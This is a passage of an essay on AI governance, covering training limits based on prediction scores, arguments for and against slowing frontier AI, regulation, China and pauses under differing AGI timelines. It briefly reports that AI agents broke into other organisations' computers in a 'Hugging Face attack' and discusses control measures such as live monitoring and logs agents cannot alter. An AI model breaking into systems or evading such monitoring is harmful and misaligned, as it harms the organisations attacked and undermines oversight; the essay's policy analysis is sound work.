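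Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies divide text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and their −log(probability) values add up to 117 for both. If the first model's developer splits the passage into 130 tokens, its score is 0.90, about the same as GPT-4's. If the second model's developer splits it into 180 tokens, its score is 0.65, which is past the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this if both models read the same text and neither had trained on it.

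Deciding where to put the limit would be harder. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, so companies could set the first limit too late. The measure also covers only pretraining, so a company could stay within the limit and still improve its model through reinforcement learning or a better harness.

### The case against slowing down

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that the head of the company winning the race shouldn't set its pace. Anthropic would benefit if everyone slowed down while it was ahead. Embedded evaluators are supposed to reduce the need to trust the company, but Mowshowitz thinks they aren't getting everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

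Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to giving the power to regulators. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also fears that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei's legislation could limit that risk by applying only to the most capable models, which few newcomers can afford to train. Any agency that could block a model would still need limits on its power, such as a duty to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

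The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Anthropic and several other leading companies signed an agreement with the president to police themselves, and the White House set up a channel with China for reporting incidents. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down. Voluntary delay lets each company respond to the faults of its own models without a regulator guessing what is safe, but it does not stop a competitor from going ahead. Freedom Bunker contrasts Anthropic's delay with Google, which it says released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

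China is an obstacle to any American limit because American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips to China while negotiating with it on safety. The restrictions could prolong the American lead, but they may also make China less willing to negotiate.

People who think the danger is overstated can point out that the Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei concedes. They can also cite Naam's evidence that agents remain unreliable at real work. Amodei worries about more capable agents that behave the same way, though he doesn't claim that the ones in the attack could have caused a catastrophe. The danger therefore depends largely on whether alignment improves faster than ability.

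### If AGI is one year away, or twenty

A six-week delay adds more than a tenth to the time left for preparation if AGI is a year away, but only 0.6% if it is twenty years away. In the second case, researchers might also spend the delay studying a kind of model that AGI won't resemble. The lost sales and delayed benefits are about the same in either case.

Two people who agree about everything except when AGI will arrive can reasonably disagree about whether to pause. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving next year, its arrival would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a year's pause would halve that danger. The pause would then have a 2.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the chance of AGI next year is only 2%, the figure falls to 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and someone who considers catastrophe far more or less likely will get a very different answer.

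People who disagree about when AGI will arrive have much less reason to disagree about basic isolation. Agents that fall well short of AGI have already broken into other organisations' computers, so it is already worth running risky tests offline, protecting model weights, monitoring agents live and keeping logs that the agents can't alter. These precautions will be in place if AGI comes in a year, and if it takes twenty, they will have prevented ordinary break-ins in the meantime. A developer could reduce the cost over that longer period by monitoring its weaker models less closely.

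Preparing for a pause before anyone needs one also makes sense in both cases. Companies can practise stopping their own training runs, agree on what would trigger a joint pause and give outsiders the access they need to check compliance. These steps would disrupt their work far less than stopping today. An agreement tied to measured ability could take effect whenever systems reach the agreed level, whether in 2027 or 2046.

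Some other measures suit only one forecast of when AGI will arrive. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is no help if AGI arrives next year, while moving most of a company's researchers to emergency safety work would be hard to sustain for two decades. Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't come in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. Repeated emergency pauses could fail in that later case, because each pause that ends without a disaster may make companies and governments less willing to join the next, even if the earlier pauses prevented one.
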